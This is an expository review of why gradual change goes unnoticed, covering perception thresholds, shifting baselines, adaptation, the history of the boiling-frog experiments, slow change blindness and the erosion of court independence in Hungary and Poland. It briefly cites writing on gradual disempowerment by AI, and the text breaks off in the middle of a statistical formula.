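# Why slow change goes unnoticed: adaptation, shifting reference points and thresholds of perception

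## What it means to miss a slow change

People sometimes accept a large change that arrives in small steps, although they would have resisted the same change had it arrived at once. Psychologists, economists, ecologists and political scientists have tried to explain this by limits of the senses, shifting standards of comparison, fading feelings, bad memory and discouragement. The everyday phrase "getting used to it" covers all of these explanations, which is unhelpful because evidence for one is often not evidence for another.

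Hungary's courts are a useful example. Viktor Orbán governed the country for 16 years before Péter Magyar defeated him, and a European Commission report of July 2026 described the effects of those years on the courts and the media (Verstl, 2026, *Orbans Erbe lastet schwer auf Ungarns Rechtsstaat*). Some of what happened was easy to see, such as András Baka losing his post for being too critical of Orbán. In August 2026, Bayer (2026) reported in *Ungarn auf Reformkurs* that Baka was about to become the country's president. Other methods were less visible. In *A Hybrid Judiciary in a Hybrid Regime*, Hanelt and Vincze (2023) describe how the government of Orbán's party, Fidesz, used patronage networks to control the judiciary. They argue that this method also avoided adverse reactions from abroad.

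If, to simplify, the courts lost a little independence in each of those 16 years, a citizen could have missed the loss at several points. She might not have noticed any difference from one year to the next. She might have noticed it but still thought the courts were normal, because "normal" had come to mean last year's courts. She might have known they were worse but felt little about it, or have forgotten how they used to work. Or she might have seen the whole decline, minded it, and done nothing.

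### Not detecting the change

Psychologists measure detection with the just-noticeable difference, the smallest difference between two stimuli that a person detects at a set rate, often 75% of trials. Someone picking the brighter of two nearly equal lamps will be right half the time by guessing. The score rises as the experimenter increases the difference in brightness, and the difference at which it reaches 75% is that person's just-noticeable difference for lamps of that brightness.

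Suppose the threshold for noticing a difference in brightness is 5 units and a lamp dims by 1 unit a year. Someone who compares each year only with the last never sees a difference that reaches the threshold, but someone who can compare the lamp with its starting level does after five years. Small steps therefore hide the change only from people who have just the recent past to compare it with. The threshold is also defined by a chosen rate of correct answers, so people can pick up some information from smaller differences. If guessing would be right half the time, someone who is right on 55% of trials is still detecting a little, and a large group could pool that information if its members' errors were independent.

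Sensory adaptation, an adjustment of the sense organs to the level of stimulation around them, makes people less aware of the absolute level but restores their sensitivity to differences around it. Wilson and Gilbert (2008), in *Explaining Away*, give the example of the pupil, which narrows in bright light and widens in dim light. After some minutes indoors, a person no longer notices how much darker the room is than the street. But someone whose eyes have adjusted can see a single bulb go out in an auditorium lit by hundreds, as Frederick and Loewenstein (1999) point out in *Hedonic Adaptation*.

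To test whether people missed a change because they could not detect it, researchers can show them the old and new states side by side and ask which is which. If people cannot tell, their standards or feelings are not needed to explain why they missed the change. If they can tell at once, either they missed it for another reason or nobody had ever shown them both states.

### Judging by a standard that has moved

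A reference point is the level against which a person judges the present as better or worse. A salary of $40,000 is a rise for someone who earned $20,000 last year and a cut for someone who earned $50,000. Wilson and Gilbert quote the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who wrote that "our perceptual apparatus is attuned to the evaluation of changes or differences" rather than of absolute amounts. If a person's reference point falls as conditions get worse, they can see every step of the decline and still find nothing wrong with the result.

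Some theories, the best known being Harry Helson's, treat the neutral level against which people judge new conditions as an average of what they have met before. Frederick and Loewenstein give reasons to doubt that one average is enough. A woman who earned $20,000 for six years, then $50,000 for two, and now earns $40,000 probably compares her pay with each of the earlier salaries on different occasions. A high standard can also last for decades after the conditions that set it have gone. Frederick and Loewenstein cite the memoirs of Russian émigrés who lost their wealth in the 1917 revolution and seem to have felt poor for the rest of their lives, because they kept judging by what they had once owned.

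A population's standard can shift even if no individual's does, because older people die and younger people judge change from the conditions they find. Ecologists call this shifting baseline syndrome. In *Global synthesis indicates widespread occurrence of shifting baseline syndrome*, Soga and Gaston (2024) reviewed 73 case studies of how people of different ages perceive the state of nature. Of the 64 measures with a clear direction, 55 showed that older people had the higher baseline. But every study sampled people at a single time, so none followed the same people as their environment declined. Older people might also remember nature as richer than it was. Soga and Gaston think this is unlikely to explain much, because nearly all the studies come from places where the environment was in fact getting worse.

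To find out whether someone's standard has moved, one has to ask separately what the facts are and how they judge them. A person whose standard has moved describes past and present correctly but calls the present normal. Even then, the judgement may partly reflect how they use words. People call the same weight "very heavy" among light weights and "very light" among heavy ones, and the psychologist S. S. Stevens argued that in such cases the label changes while the sensation may not. Opinion surveys have this problem too. For the European Commission's *2026 EU Justice Scoreboard* (2026), interviewers asked people to rate their courts' independence "from what you know", with four answers from "very good" to "very bad" and no stated level to compare with. In 20 member states the public's rating was stable or better than in 2016. The courts there could have held up, but a steady rating would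 also result if courts and standards had both declined, and one cannot tell which happened from the survey alone.

### Ceasing to feel it

Hedonic adaptation is the fading of the pleasure or pain that a lasting change first causes. Frederick and Loewenstein distinguish two ways this can happen, using the example of a man newly locked in a seven-foot cell. At first he is miserable, and a nine-foot cell seems hardly better. If his neutral point then shifts to the seven-foot cell, his misery lifts and he starts to see the larger cell as worth having. If he instead becomes desensitised, his misery also lifts, but he cares even less than before about the extra two feet.

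The two prisoners look equally calm from outside, but an observer could tell them apart by offering a slight improvement or threatening a slight loss, because they would respond differently. The difference is large when an institution declines slowly. Citizens whose neutral point has moved should still object to the next cut, while desensitised citizens should let it pass.

Habituation is closely related, and biologists define it narrowly. *Habituation to pain* quotes the standard definition from Rankin and colleagues (2009), "a behavioral response decrement that results from repeated stimulation". They exclude declines caused by tired senses or muscles. Fruit flies, for example, jump at a smell, but jump less each time it returns. *Olfactory Jump Reflex Habituation in Drosophila and Effects of Classical Conditioning Mutations* reports that the jump comes back at once if an experimenter then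 shakes the flies hard. Tired muscles could not recover that fast, so the flies must have been able to smell and jump all along. A newspaper reader who skims the tenth report of a dismissed judge may be in a similar condition. If so, an unrelated shock could restore the reaction, though not in a reader who had never taken in the reports.

Feelings do not always fade. Frederick and Loewenstein found few studies in which people adapted to noise. In one study they reviewed, researchers interviewed residents near a new highway four months and sixteen months after it opened. Between the interviews, the residents' irritation did not drop, and the share who expected never to adjust rose from 30% to 52%.

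Most of this evidence concerns conditions that stay the same after the first change, whereas a slow decline continues. If air pollution doubles and people's rating of the air drops from 4 to 3 on a five-point scale, it is unclear whether they have adapted, become more sensitive or done neither. Frederick and Loewenstein make the same point about multiple sclerosis, in which patients have to cope with new impairments as well as old ones. Their mood may worsen even while they adapt, because the disease progresses faster than they adapt to it. Steady mood in a worsening condition would be good evidence of adaptation, but falling mood does little to show whether people have adapted.

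### Misremembering the past

A person with a steady standard will still miss a decline if she believes that things were always like this. Only a record from the time can show the decline, because her own memory is in question. Frederick and Loewenstein warn that people tend to reconstruct their past feelings from their theories about how feelings change.

Gao, zu Ermgassen and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing environmental misperceptions for nature recovery*, compared residents' perceptions of environmental change with official records in Qunli New Town, a recently built district of Harbin, China. The records showed that the number of fish species in the local river fell from 79 in the 1970s to 34 in 2000 and recovered to 64 by 2020, and that water quality began to improve in 2009. The researchers asked 1,018 people about fish, water and green space. A majority correctly identified how all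 three had changed, even though few residents can observe the number of fish species for themselves. People's knowledge depended on how long they had known the place, and age made no significant difference.

Respondents made several kinds of mistakes. About a third (32%) said they paid little attention to nature during their visits, which is a failure of detection. Another 16% had forgotten something they once knew about the local environment. Almost half (48%) chose the wrong years for the start of a wetland's restoration. Those who got their information from state-run television knew less about the earlier state of the area, and one interviewee had gathered from it that the river was never seriously polluted in this century. The change in Harbin was a decline followed by a recovery, so the result does not directly apply to steady decline, but it does count against the idea that people are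 generally blind to gradual change.

Survey respondents can give the same contented answer whether they have misremembered the past or their standard has changed. Showing them a record of the past distinguishes the two, because people who have misremembered may well be dismayed by it, while people whose standard has changed already knew what it contains.

### Noticing without acting

Many people in Poland noticed that something was wrong after governments began to intervene in the courts in 2015. A failure to notice therefore doesn't explain what these people did or failed to do about it. According to Eurostat figures in Trading Economics' *Perceived Independence Of The Justice System*, 50% of Poles rated the independence of their courts as good in 2017, but only 23% did in 2023. Euronews (2025) reports that 29% called it "very bad" in 2025.

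People who notice a slow change but don't act on it say at the time, in private if speaking openly is risky, that they see the loss and dislike it. Some have concluded that resistance is useless. Others may think it takes too much risk or effort, or be waiting for someone else to start. One test is to watch what happens when action becomes easy or likely to succeed. People who had noticed all along should move quickly, while people who had not will first need to be told about the change.

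It is harder to tell whether Hungarians noticed the decline. In 2025, 38% of them rated their courts' independence as good, and 24% fell under "unknown", the largest such share in Trading Economics' list of countries. But Estonia's share was 23%, and most Estonians think well of their courts, so a high share of non-answers is not in itself a sign of decline. Orbán's defeat does not settle the question either, because voters may have seen the damage for years and waited for a challenger who could win, or have seen it late, or have voted mainly about something else.

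### How courts differ from heat and light

Abstract social goods, such as privacy, autonomy and fair courts, are things that a society can have more or less of but that people can't sense directly. Writers on AI risk ask whether such goods could decline unnoticed, because a society that gradually hands its decisions to AI systems might also lose these goods gradually. Some of these writers call this prospect gradual disempowerment. If people didn't notice the loss or didn't mind it, they might not object until objecting could no longer change anything.

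People have no sense organ for the independence of judges, which limits what laboratory findings can prove about why its loss goes unnoticed. Sensory adaptation in the strict sense, such as the pupil adjusting to light, cannot hide that loss. Findings about reference points, fading emotion and false memory could apply more easily, because these do not depend on a sense organ. Even so, Wilson and Gilbert expect emotional adaptation to have a quite different explanation from sensory adaptation, because people adapt to events by changing what the events mean to them.

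There is also no agreed unit for measuring the decline of a justice system, whereas an experimenter who dims a lamp by 2% knows the size of the change. The European Commission publishes dozens of separate indicators on justice systems, declines to combine them into a single ranking, and notes that its figures on legal safeguards do not measure how well the safeguards work. Without a unit, nobody can say whether a year's loss was smaller than a just-noticeable difference, or whether two countries declined at the same speed.

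People learn about courts from reports of particular events, such as a trial, a scandal or a dismissal. This can make a gradual loss easier to notice than a dimming lamp, because some of those events are as conspicuous as Baka's removal. But the loss can also be harder to notice, because someone may be managing the evidence, which doesn't happen when a room slowly warms. A government can choose patronage over open purges, and state television can describe a dirty river as clean.

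The loss also reaches different people at different times. A judge may know within weeks that a sensitive case has gone to a more pliable colleague. The parties to that case may suspect it, a company may find out when it sues a ministry, and a citizen who never goes to court may live through all 16 years without encountering the loss directly. One survey in the Commission's scoreboard asked judges whether, in the previous three years, anyone had allocated cases against the rules to influence the outcome. Hardly any member of the public could answer that from experience. Whether "people" noticed the decline of a court therefore depends on which people one asks. A society can contain all five failures at once, along with many citizens who saw the change early and said so.

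## The boiling frog story and experiments with slow heating

People who warn about gradual decline often tell a story in which a frog thrown into boiling water jumps out, but a frog in cool water that is slowly heated stays until it dies. The story goes back to experiments in the 1860s and 1870s, when German physiologists slowly heated frogs. Some of the frogs sat still until the heat killed them, although the water never came near boiling.

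### Frogs without brains

The physiologists were at first more interested in consciousness than in gradual change. *The Curious Case of the Decapitated Frog* (Klein, 2016) traces the dispute to experiments that Eduard Pflüger published in 1853. A frog without a brain will wipe acid off its thigh with one foot. If the experimenter amputates that foot and reapplies the acid, the frog usually tries another foot or rubs its thigh against something. The frog seemed to choose a new means to the same end, which many people took as a mark of consciousness, so Pflüger concluded that the spinal cord could produce consciousness without the brain.

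Slow heating was another way to test whether the spinal cord could feel. If it could, a brainless frog might be expected to flee from hot water as an intact one does. In 1869 Goltz devoted a chapter of *Beiträge zur Lehre von den Functionen der Nervencentren des Frosches* to the seat of the frog's soul. He heated water from 17.5 °C to 56 °C in about ten minutes. The intact frog tried to escape once the water reached 25 °C, while the brainless frog stayed where it was.

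Physiologists disagreed about why the frog stayed in the slowly heated water. George Henry Lewes, Pflüger's main ally in Britain, thought it had lost its sensitivity to temperature. Foster replied in *Effects of Temperature on Reflex Action*, an 1873 letter to *Nature*, that a frog with only its toes in gradually heated water does withdraw its leg. He thought slow heating was a very weak stimulus, and had noticed that late in the heating the frogs responded less to both chemicals and heat. A frog might therefore sit still because the warming was too slow to trigger a response, or because the heat had already disabled it.

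### Heinzmann's intact frogs

Physiologists already knew that gradual heat could kill a motor nerve without making the muscle twitch. In *Ueber die Wirkung sehr allmäliger Aenderungen thermischer Reize auf die Empfindungsnerven* (1872), Heinzmann, a medical student at Jena, asked whether sensory nerves behaved the same way, so that a frog could die of heat without trying to protect itself. Heinzmann heated the water with a gas flame the size of a lentil.

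The first trials used frogs whose cerebral hemispheres he had destroyed. One frog did not move while the water around one of its legs warmed from 23 °C to 38.6 °C in 80 minutes. That leg became rigid, but the frog reacted vigorously when its other leg went into the water. Another kept still for 55 minutes as the water warmed to 34 °C, but moved at once when the temperature accidentally jumped by one degree.

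Intact frogs were harder to test. Heinzmann hung two from a hook through the jaw, but both trials soon ended, one because the frog kept trying to escape and grabbing at the hook. A third, slung painlessly under its forelegs, kept still, but he worried that it might have been too tired to flee. He then let frogs sit on moss in a glass basin and watched them through holes in a cardboard screen. One could have jumped away at any moment, but it sat still for 95 minutes while the water warmed from 23 °C to 39 °C, by which time it was completely rigid.

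These trials show that an intact frog can sit through slow heating, but not how often it will. Heinzmann wrote that very many attempts failed because the frog moved, sometimes after a door slammed, and he did not count these failures. In one cooling trial, a frog tried to escape at −4 °C although nothing had disturbed it. He attributed this to a voluntary movement of the kind that had often spoiled his experiments. If he explained the movements of heated frogs the same way, he could have discarded trials in which the frog moved because it was hot.

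His results also support Foster's suspicion that heat disables the animal. After five minutes in water at 37 °C, frogs stopped responding to tweezers, a flame, acetic acid and electric shocks, and recovered only after 20 to 25 minutes. When he suddenly dipped a frog's leg into warm water, the frog reacted only if the water was at about 36–38 °C. So slow heating disabled a frog at about the same temperature that made it react to a sudden dip. This problem is smaller in his cooling experiments, where winter frogs reacted to sudden dipping at about 0 °C, but some that he cooled slowly sat still until they froze several degrees lower.

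### The importance of the heating rate

In 1875 Carl Fratscher published results from heating frogs even more slowly. Two of them stayed in the water until they stopped breathing. A third stayed calm while the water warmed from 21 °C to 25 °C in 31 minutes. Fratscher then enlarged the flame, and the frog became agitated and tried to escape as the water warmed from 26 °C to 29 °C in five minutes. In 1888 the American biologist William Thompson Sedgwick explained the conflict between the earlier results by the speed of heating. Goltz had heated his frogs about twenty times as fast as Heinzmann had, and Sedgwick concluded that even a normal frog will not react if the heating is gradual enough.

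The psychologist Edward Wheeler Scripture brought the finding to a wider readership in *The New Psychology* (1897), where he wrote that a live frog "can actually be boiled without a movement". His example was a frog found dead after two and a half hours of heating at 0.002 °C per second. At that rate the water would have warmed by only 18 °C. Heating it from 20 °C to boiling would have taken about 11 hours, so the frog died long before the water could have boiled.

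Modern biologists mostly reject the story. Gizmodo's *Frogs are not okay with being slowly boiled alive, metaphors be damned* describes how Victor Hutchison, a zoologist at the University of Oklahoma, put frogs in cold water and gradually warmed it. Hutchison called the legend entirely incorrect. Herpetologists measure a species' critical thermal maximum, the temperature at which an animal's movements become so disorganised that it can no longer escape. To find it, they usually warm the water by about 1 °C per minute. According to Hutchison, the frogs become more active as the water warms and jump out if they can.

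That rate is still five to eight times as fast as the heating in which the nineteenth-century frogs stayed motionless. The slowest rate in a bullfrog study by Guevara-Molina, Gomes and Camacho (2020) was closer, at about the same as Heinzmann's.

| Experiment | Warming | Rate (°C per minute) | What the frogs did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goltz, intact frog | 17.5 to 56 °C in about 10 min | 3.9 | Tried to escape from 25 °C |
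| Hutchison's description of modern tests | Varies by species | About 1 | Became more active, jumped out if they could |
| Fratscher, larger flame | 26 to 29 °C in 5 min | 0.6 | Tried to escape |
| Guevara-Molina and colleagues, dry container | Several rates | 0.17–0.87 | All 15 normally hydrated frogs left |
| Heinzmann, intact frog | 21 to 37.8 °C in 86 min | 0.20 | Sat still |
| Heinzmann, intact frog | 23 to 39 °C in 95 min | 0.17 | Sat still |
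| Fratscher, small flame | 20 to 38 °C in 136 min | 0.13 | Stayed and died |

The bullfrogs left the container at an average body temperature of 35.9 °C, and the heating rate did not affect that temperature. This is hard to reconcile with Sedgwick's explanation, at least at the rates Heinzmann used, although bullfrogs in a dry container may behave differently from other frogs in water. Dehydration mattered more than heating rate, as 8 of 15 severely dehydrated bullfrogs did not leave and died.

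Some other animals behave more like the frog in the story. *Electrophysiological Investigation of Different Methods of Anesthesia in Lobster and Crayfish* describes an experiment, prompted by the urban legend, that heated three lobsters and seven crayfish from 7 °C to 40 °C at about 1 °C per minute. The animals died without apparent stress or movement. Electrodes in their nervous systems showed that responses to stimulation faded into the background signal as the water warmed above 32 °C, so these animals too may have lost the ability to react before they died.

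### Slow warming of human skin

Heinzmann also tried slow heating on people. He put two fingers into a glass of mercury while his professor, W. Preyer, warmed or cooled it out of sight. In one trial, the mercury warmed from 35.8 °C to 37.1 °C in seven minutes, or 0.19 °C per minute, and Heinzmann felt no change. When it then rose suddenly to 38.3 °C, he felt the warmth. In another trial, it cooled by 4 °C in 15 minutes and he did not notice. Some other observers mistook warming for cooling.

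Almost a century later, Dan Kenshalo and colleagues (1968) measured how much skin temperature has to change before a person feels it, at different rates of change. In the three people whose results they plotted, the threshold was about the same at all rates above 0.1 °C per second (6 °C per minute). At slower rates, a larger change was needed. All the frog experiments in the table, including Goltz's "fast" heating, were in this slower range for human skin.

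Adaptation can explain why the speed of warming matters. Suppose the skin's neutral point moves halfway to the skin's current temperature every minute. If the skin warms by 0.2 °C per minute, it never gets more than 0.4 °C ahead of the neutral point. If it warms by 6 °C per minute, it is several degrees ahead within the first minute. A person who feels only the difference between skin temperature and the neutral point could miss the slow change for as long as the neutral point keeps moving.

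The neutral point can move only so far. In a related experiment, Kenshalo had four people adjust a metal plate on their skin so that it always felt just noticeably warm, or just noticeably cool. As their skin adapted, they had to keep making the plate warmer or cooler, and the temperature at which they no longer needed to change it marked the limit of complete adaptation. The limits vary with the person and the patch of skin, but are roughly 30 °C and 36 °C. A steady temperature between them eventually feels neither warm nor cool, while one outside them continues to feel warm or cool. A person in a slowly heated bath could therefore not notice the first few degrees of warming, but would later feel hot even if the heating stopped.

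Researchers do not agree on what counts as slow. Harding and Loescher (2005), in *Adaptation to warming but not cooling at slow rates of stimulus change*, tested rates of 18 to 60 °C per minute, all faster than the rate beyond which speed no longer affected Kenshalo's subjects. They still found adaptation to warming, but not to cooling. Reaction time may be one reason for such disagreements. If the temperature keeps changing while a person presses a button, fast changes will seem to need a larger difference to be noticed than they do, so Harding and Loescher also used a method that excludes reaction time. Published thresholds also range from 0.003 °C to 10 °C, depending on the starting temperature, the part of the body and the area of skin.

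### The frog in politics, business and writing on AI

People have used the story to support many causes. In 1960 Walter Trohan, a *Chicago Tribune* columnist, used it against Americans who wanted to ease the Cold War. Al Gore used it about the environment in a 1989 newspaper article and again in the 2006 film *An Inconvenient Truth*, in which someone rescues the frog. Libertarians have told it about civil liberties, and Patricia Evans told it in 1996 about people whose partners abuse them verbally. In business it can have the opposite moral, that managers should introduce changes gradually if they want staff to accept them.

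These versions describe different failures. In a book by the management writer Manfred Kets de Vries, the frog fails to detect the small rises in temperature. Evans writes of partners who slowly adapt, which sounds more like a moving standard or a fading feeling. Chace's *On boiling frogs* gives a version in which the frog becomes drowsy and so loses its ability to respond, as Heinzmann's frogs may have done. Chace, who writes about AI, names another management writer, Charles Handy, among the many people who have told the story, and says it is untrue but a good metaphor.

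In 1995 the magazine *Fast Company* checked Kets de Vries's version of the story, according to Improbable Research (2006). The Harvard biologist Douglas Melton said that a frog dropped into boiling water would die instead of jumping out, and that a frog in cold water would leave before it got hot. The journalist James Fallows began campaigning in 2006 for people to stop telling the story, but relented in 2009, after the economist Paul Krugman used it while pointing out that real frogs behave differently. Legal Planet's *Frogs, Boiling Water, and Climate Change* (2011) joked that people must be dumber than frogs, because frogs do jump out.

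The legal scholar Eugene Volokh argued in 2003 that the behaviour of real frogs does not matter, since people also talk usefully about ostriches with their heads in the sand. This is fair when a speaker uses the story only to illustrate how a slow change could be missed, but less so when the speaker presents it as evidence. In a 1990 lecture on climate change, the British diplomat Crispin Tickell told the story as an experiment with lessons for humans, and went on to say that people are hardly aware of changes that take generations. That may be true, but it would not follow even if real frogs stayed in the heating water, because people, unlike frogs, have past temperature records and can warn one another. The story also leaves out people who notice the change but have given up.

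Researchers can test the claim on people directly. Finance researchers named a hypothesis about investors after the frog, and Offerman and van der Veen (2015) borrowed it in *How to subsidize contributions to public goods*. In their experiment, people could contribute to a project that benefited their whole group, and the researchers raised a subsidy on contributions either quickly or very gradually. Raising it to an intermediate level had a modest effect at either speed. Raising it to a substantial level had a strong effect when done quickly but only a modest one when done gradually. So people can respond less to a large change because it comes slowly, as the story implies. But they may have failed to notice how far the subsidy had risen, or they may have noticed and kept to a habit formed when it was low.

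## Thresholds for changes in sights and numbers

When skin temperature changed slowly, Kenshalo's volunteers needed a larger change to notice it. Thresholds also depend on the starting level. Adding one candle visibly brightens a dark room, but not a room already lit by five hundred.

### From Weber's law to Fechner's logarithm

The German physiologist Ernst Heinrich Weber found this pattern in the nineteenth century, when he asked people to compare weights. Weber's law states that the just-noticeable difference is proportional to the starting magnitude. García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana (2026), in *Psychometric functions for temporal discrimination*, write it as ΔS = k × S, where S is the starting magnitude, ΔS is the just-noticeable difference, and k is the Weber fraction.

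The first estimate of k for light predates Weber's law. Solomon (2013), in *Visual Psychophysics*, describes how Pierre Bouguer, whose book appeared in 1729, lit a screen with two candles and used a rod to cast a shadow on it. He moved one candle back until the shadow disappeared. The distances imply a Weber fraction (k) of about 0.015, which means a person needs a rise of 1.5 units to notice that a lamp of 100 units has become brighter, and a rise of 15 units for a lamp of 1,000.

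In 1860 Gustav Fechner used Weber's law to build a scale of sensation. He assumed that every just-noticeable difference adds the same amount to how bright a light looks. If k is 0.015, each step multiplies the light by 1.015, so about 47 steps take it from 100 units to 200, and another 47 take it from 200 to 400. On this scale, the two rises look equally large, although the second adds twice as much light. Equal ratios therefore produce equal changes in sensation, which makes the scale logarithmic: ψ = c × log(S), where ψ is the perceived magnitude and c is a constant.

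Weber's law holds better in some conditions than in others. According to Solomon, the fraction for light stays constant over at least five orders of magnitude when people compare two separate lights against a dark background. The law holds poorly when they only have to see a border between two areas, as in Bouguer's task. *How animals discriminate between stimulus magnitudes* (Worsley, Schroeder and Dixit, 2025) collected 40 estimates from experiments on 29 species, from roundworms to mammals. The average was very close to Weber's law, but only 13 of the individual estimates were. In ten cases, the animals' discrimination worsened faster than the law predicts as magnitudes rose, and in eight it worsened more slowly. In three it improved, and in the other six the magnitude made no reliable difference.

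Fechner's logarithm does not follow from Weber's law, even where the law holds. Whether someone can tell two lights apart depends on how much the brain's response differs between them and how much that response fluctuates when the light stays the same. Zhou, Duong and Simoncelli (2024), in *A unified framework for perceived magnitude and discriminability of sensory stimuli*, therefore express sensitivity as the rate at which the average response rises with the stimulus, divided by the standard deviation of the response. Under Weber's law, this ratio is inversely proportional to the stimulus's intensity. A logarithmic response with constant noise fits this pattern, but so does a response that rises in direct proportion to the light, provided that its noise does too. In that second case, a lamp twice as bright produces twice the response, and people miss small differences between bright lamps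 only because the noise is larger.

S. S. Stevens asked people to rate intensities directly and found that their ratings rose as a power of the stimulus intensity. Zhou and colleagues give the exponent as 0.33 for the brightness of a small target and 3.5 for electric shocks to the fingertips. Doubling the light raises its rating by about a quarter, while doubling the shock raises its rating elevenfold. Stevens thought this refuted Fechner. Zhou and colleagues show that Weber's law is compatible with any such exponent if noise grows in proportion to the average response, though they add that both Weber's law and the power law fail at low intensities. *A Unified Theory of Psychophysical Laws in Auditory Intensity Perception* recounts that adding up just-noticeable differences failed to predict how loud people found two different sounds. Counting the just-noticeable differences a society has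 lost would therefore not be enough to know how large the loss seemed to its people.

### Small steps and long drifts

Bouguer wrote that people can judge the strength of two sensations directly only "when they affect us at the same instant". His 1.5% threshold is for lights seen together. People comparing what they see across years have to rely on memory, which makes the comparison harder, but small losses also add up over that time.

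If a town's street lamps lose 1% of their light each year, they give 18% less after 20 years, which is more than 13 just-noticeable differences. Anyone who put an old lamp next to a new one would see the loss, and someone who had recorded light meter readings over those years could detect it from the readings alone.

### Gradual changes in full view

People often miss a large change in a picture if it coincides with a blink, an eye movement or a flash of blank screen. Psychologists call this change blindness. Until 2000 most of them assumed that people would notice the change without such a disruption, because it would attract their attention.

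In *Change blindness in the absence of a visual disruption*, Simons, Franconeri and Reimer (2000) showed people photographs in which a single object gradually appeared, vanished or changed colour over 12 seconds. Participants knew that something would change, searched for it, and then clicked on its location. Other participants saw the original photograph for about 11 seconds, a blank screen for a quarter of a second, and then the altered photograph. To measure how often people would guess correctly by luck, the researchers showed another group only one photograph from each pair and asked what they thought might change.

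| What changed | Found when the pictures switched instantly | Found when the change took 12 seconds | Found across a blank screen | Guessed from one picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An object appeared or vanished | 97% | 64% | 57% | 16% |
| An object changed colour | 92% | 31% | 41% | 20% |

For objects, the difference between the gradual change and the blank screen could easily be due to chance. For colours, people did slightly better with the blank screen. Since 20% of guesses were right, they may have seen far fewer than 31% of the gradual colour changes. The size of the changed area made no reliable difference. Participants could see the change happening if they attended to the right spot, so they missed changes because of where their attention was rather than the limits of their senses.

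Simons and colleagues suggest that people watching a gradual change expect it to draw their attention, so they don't try to memorise the scene. One woman in a pilot study realised that waiting to notice the change wasn't working, so she began studying each picture at the start, closing her eyes until the film ended, and comparing the final picture with what she remembered.

Her method requires remembering the starting point, and gradual change can replace that memory. In *Sustained change blindness to incremental scene rotation*, Hollingworth and Henderson (2004) rotated the view of a scene one degree at a time. Participants often came to accept a considerably different view as the one they had started with. But when the scene jumped back to the first view, people who had missed the rotation reliably noticed the jump. Their memory had apparently changed along with the scene, so the original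 view now looked different. If something similar happens with institutions, people who missed a slow loss might experience a sudden restoration as a disturbance.

*Memory representations during slow change blindness* (Frey, Koenig and colleagues, 2024) examined what people remember after missing a change. Part of a picture slowly changed colour over 16 seconds, and participants then judged whether a comparison picture matched what they had just seen. People who missed the change had a precise memory of the latest colours, which a new image easily wiped out, and a more durable memory that was too vague to distinguish stages of the change. These memories would hardly have helped them compare the beginning with the end, though a photograph of the beginning would have.

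### A pull towards the recent past

People may also miss a slow change because they judge the present to be more like the past than it is. In *Illusion of visual stability through active perceptual serial dependence*, Manassi and Whitney (2022) showed 47 people a 30-second film of a face that gradually aged, then asked how old the final face was. The average answer was 20.2 years, compared with 25.5 among people who saw the final face without the film. When the film ran from old to young, viewers overestimated the age of the final face by about five years. Both films biased judgements towards the face's earlier appearance, an effect psychologists call serial dependence.

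The pull was 1.5 times the just-noticeable difference for the film, so difficulty telling neighbouring ages apart cannot fully explain it. It was weaker when the face aged in a few large jumps instead of smoothly, and stronger when visual noise covered the face. Both results are relevant to slow decline, which happens in small steps and often with unclear evidence.

*Slow change blindness from serial dependence* (Frey and Whitney, 2026) repeated the idea with a cartoon couch that changed colour for up to 40 seconds. Of 198 people, 78% said they had not noticed a change. People were asked the couch's colour while it was still on the screen, but they tended to pick a colour from earlier in the film. Their errors grew with the amount of change they had watched, whereas a fixed delay would have produced errors of constant size. Those who watched for the full 40 seconds chose roughly the colour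 the couch had been 27 seconds earlier.

In another experiment the couch suddenly became a boat of the same colour just as the question appeared. The average error fell from 18 degrees on the colour circle to 6, and 53% of people now reported a change. Frey and Whitney acknowledge that some of them may have meant the change from couch to boat, so the smaller error is better evidence that the pull towards past colours depends on seeing the same object continue. Twelve people who knew from many laboratory trials that the couch could change still reported colours from the past.

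Researchers disagree about whether people in such experiments see the earlier state or only report it. Manassi and Whitney think they see it, because each viewer made a single judgement and did not know the question beforehand. *Attractive serial dependence arises during decision-making* argues instead that the senses exaggerate differences from the previous stimulus, and that the pull towards the past arises later, when people decide what to answer. A purely visual effect would be irrelevant to courts, but an effect on decisions might also occur when an inspector rates the same court every year and last year's rating influences this year's. However, the films lasted less than a minute, and the viewers could not consult a record or ask someone else.

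### Numbers of dots and numbers of lives

People can compare quantities roughly without counting them. In *Exact and Approximate Arithmetic in an Amazonian Indigene Group* (2004), Pierre Pica, Stanislas Dehaene and colleagues estimated a Weber fraction for number of 0.12 in French adults and 0.17 in speakers of Mundurukú, an Amazonian language without exact words for numbers above about five. At a fraction of 0.12, a person glancing at a cloud of 100 dots can reliably tell that another cloud is larger only if it has about 112 dots or more.

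That limit disappears when people count, because anyone who can read numbers knows that 99 is less than 100. But detecting a difference does not settle how much it matters to the reader. In *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life*, David Fetherstonhaugh, Paul Slovic and colleagues (1997) asked people to evaluate programmes that would each save 4,500 lives by providing clean water to a refugee camp. People valued the programme more if the camp held 11,000 refugees than if it held 250,000. The lives saved were 41% of the smaller camp and less than 2% of the larger one.

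In another of their studies, people stated how many lives a medical institute would have to save to deserve a $10 million grant. The median answer was 9,000 when 15,000 people were at risk and 100,000 when 290,000 were at risk. If respondents had cared only about the number of lives saved, the two answers would have been the same. If they had cared only about the proportion saved, the second would have been 174,000. They seem to have considered both. Slovic and Fetherstonhaugh called the declining sensitivity to each additional life "psychophysical numbing" because it resembles the declining sensitivity to each additional candle.

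These studies compared situations of different sizes and did not follow anyone through a gradual loss. Judging by proportions could make such a loss seem either more or less alarming. Suppose a country has 100 independent judges and its government replaces five a year. In the sixteenth year, the five are a fifth of the 25 who remain, but they add less than 7% to the 75 already replaced. Someone who thinks about the remaining judges should become more alarmed every year, while someone who thinks about the total replaced may become numb.

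### How soon anyone could know

Some declines go unnoticed because there is not yet enough evidence to detect them. Comparing people with an ideal observer, a hypothetical judge who makes the best possible use of the data, can show when there is enough evidence and people still miss the decline. Engineers use the Cramér–Rao bound in a similar way. Zhou and colleagues describe it as the smallest error anyone can achieve in recovering a signal from noisy measurements.

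Suppose the independence of a country's courts truly falls by 1 point a year on a 100-point index. Each yearly reading contains a random error with a standard deviation of 5 points. The ideal observer fits a straight line to the readings and asks whether its slope is more than twice its standard error, a common test for whether a trend is real. With n readings, the standard error of the slope is

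5 / √(n(n² − 1) / 12).

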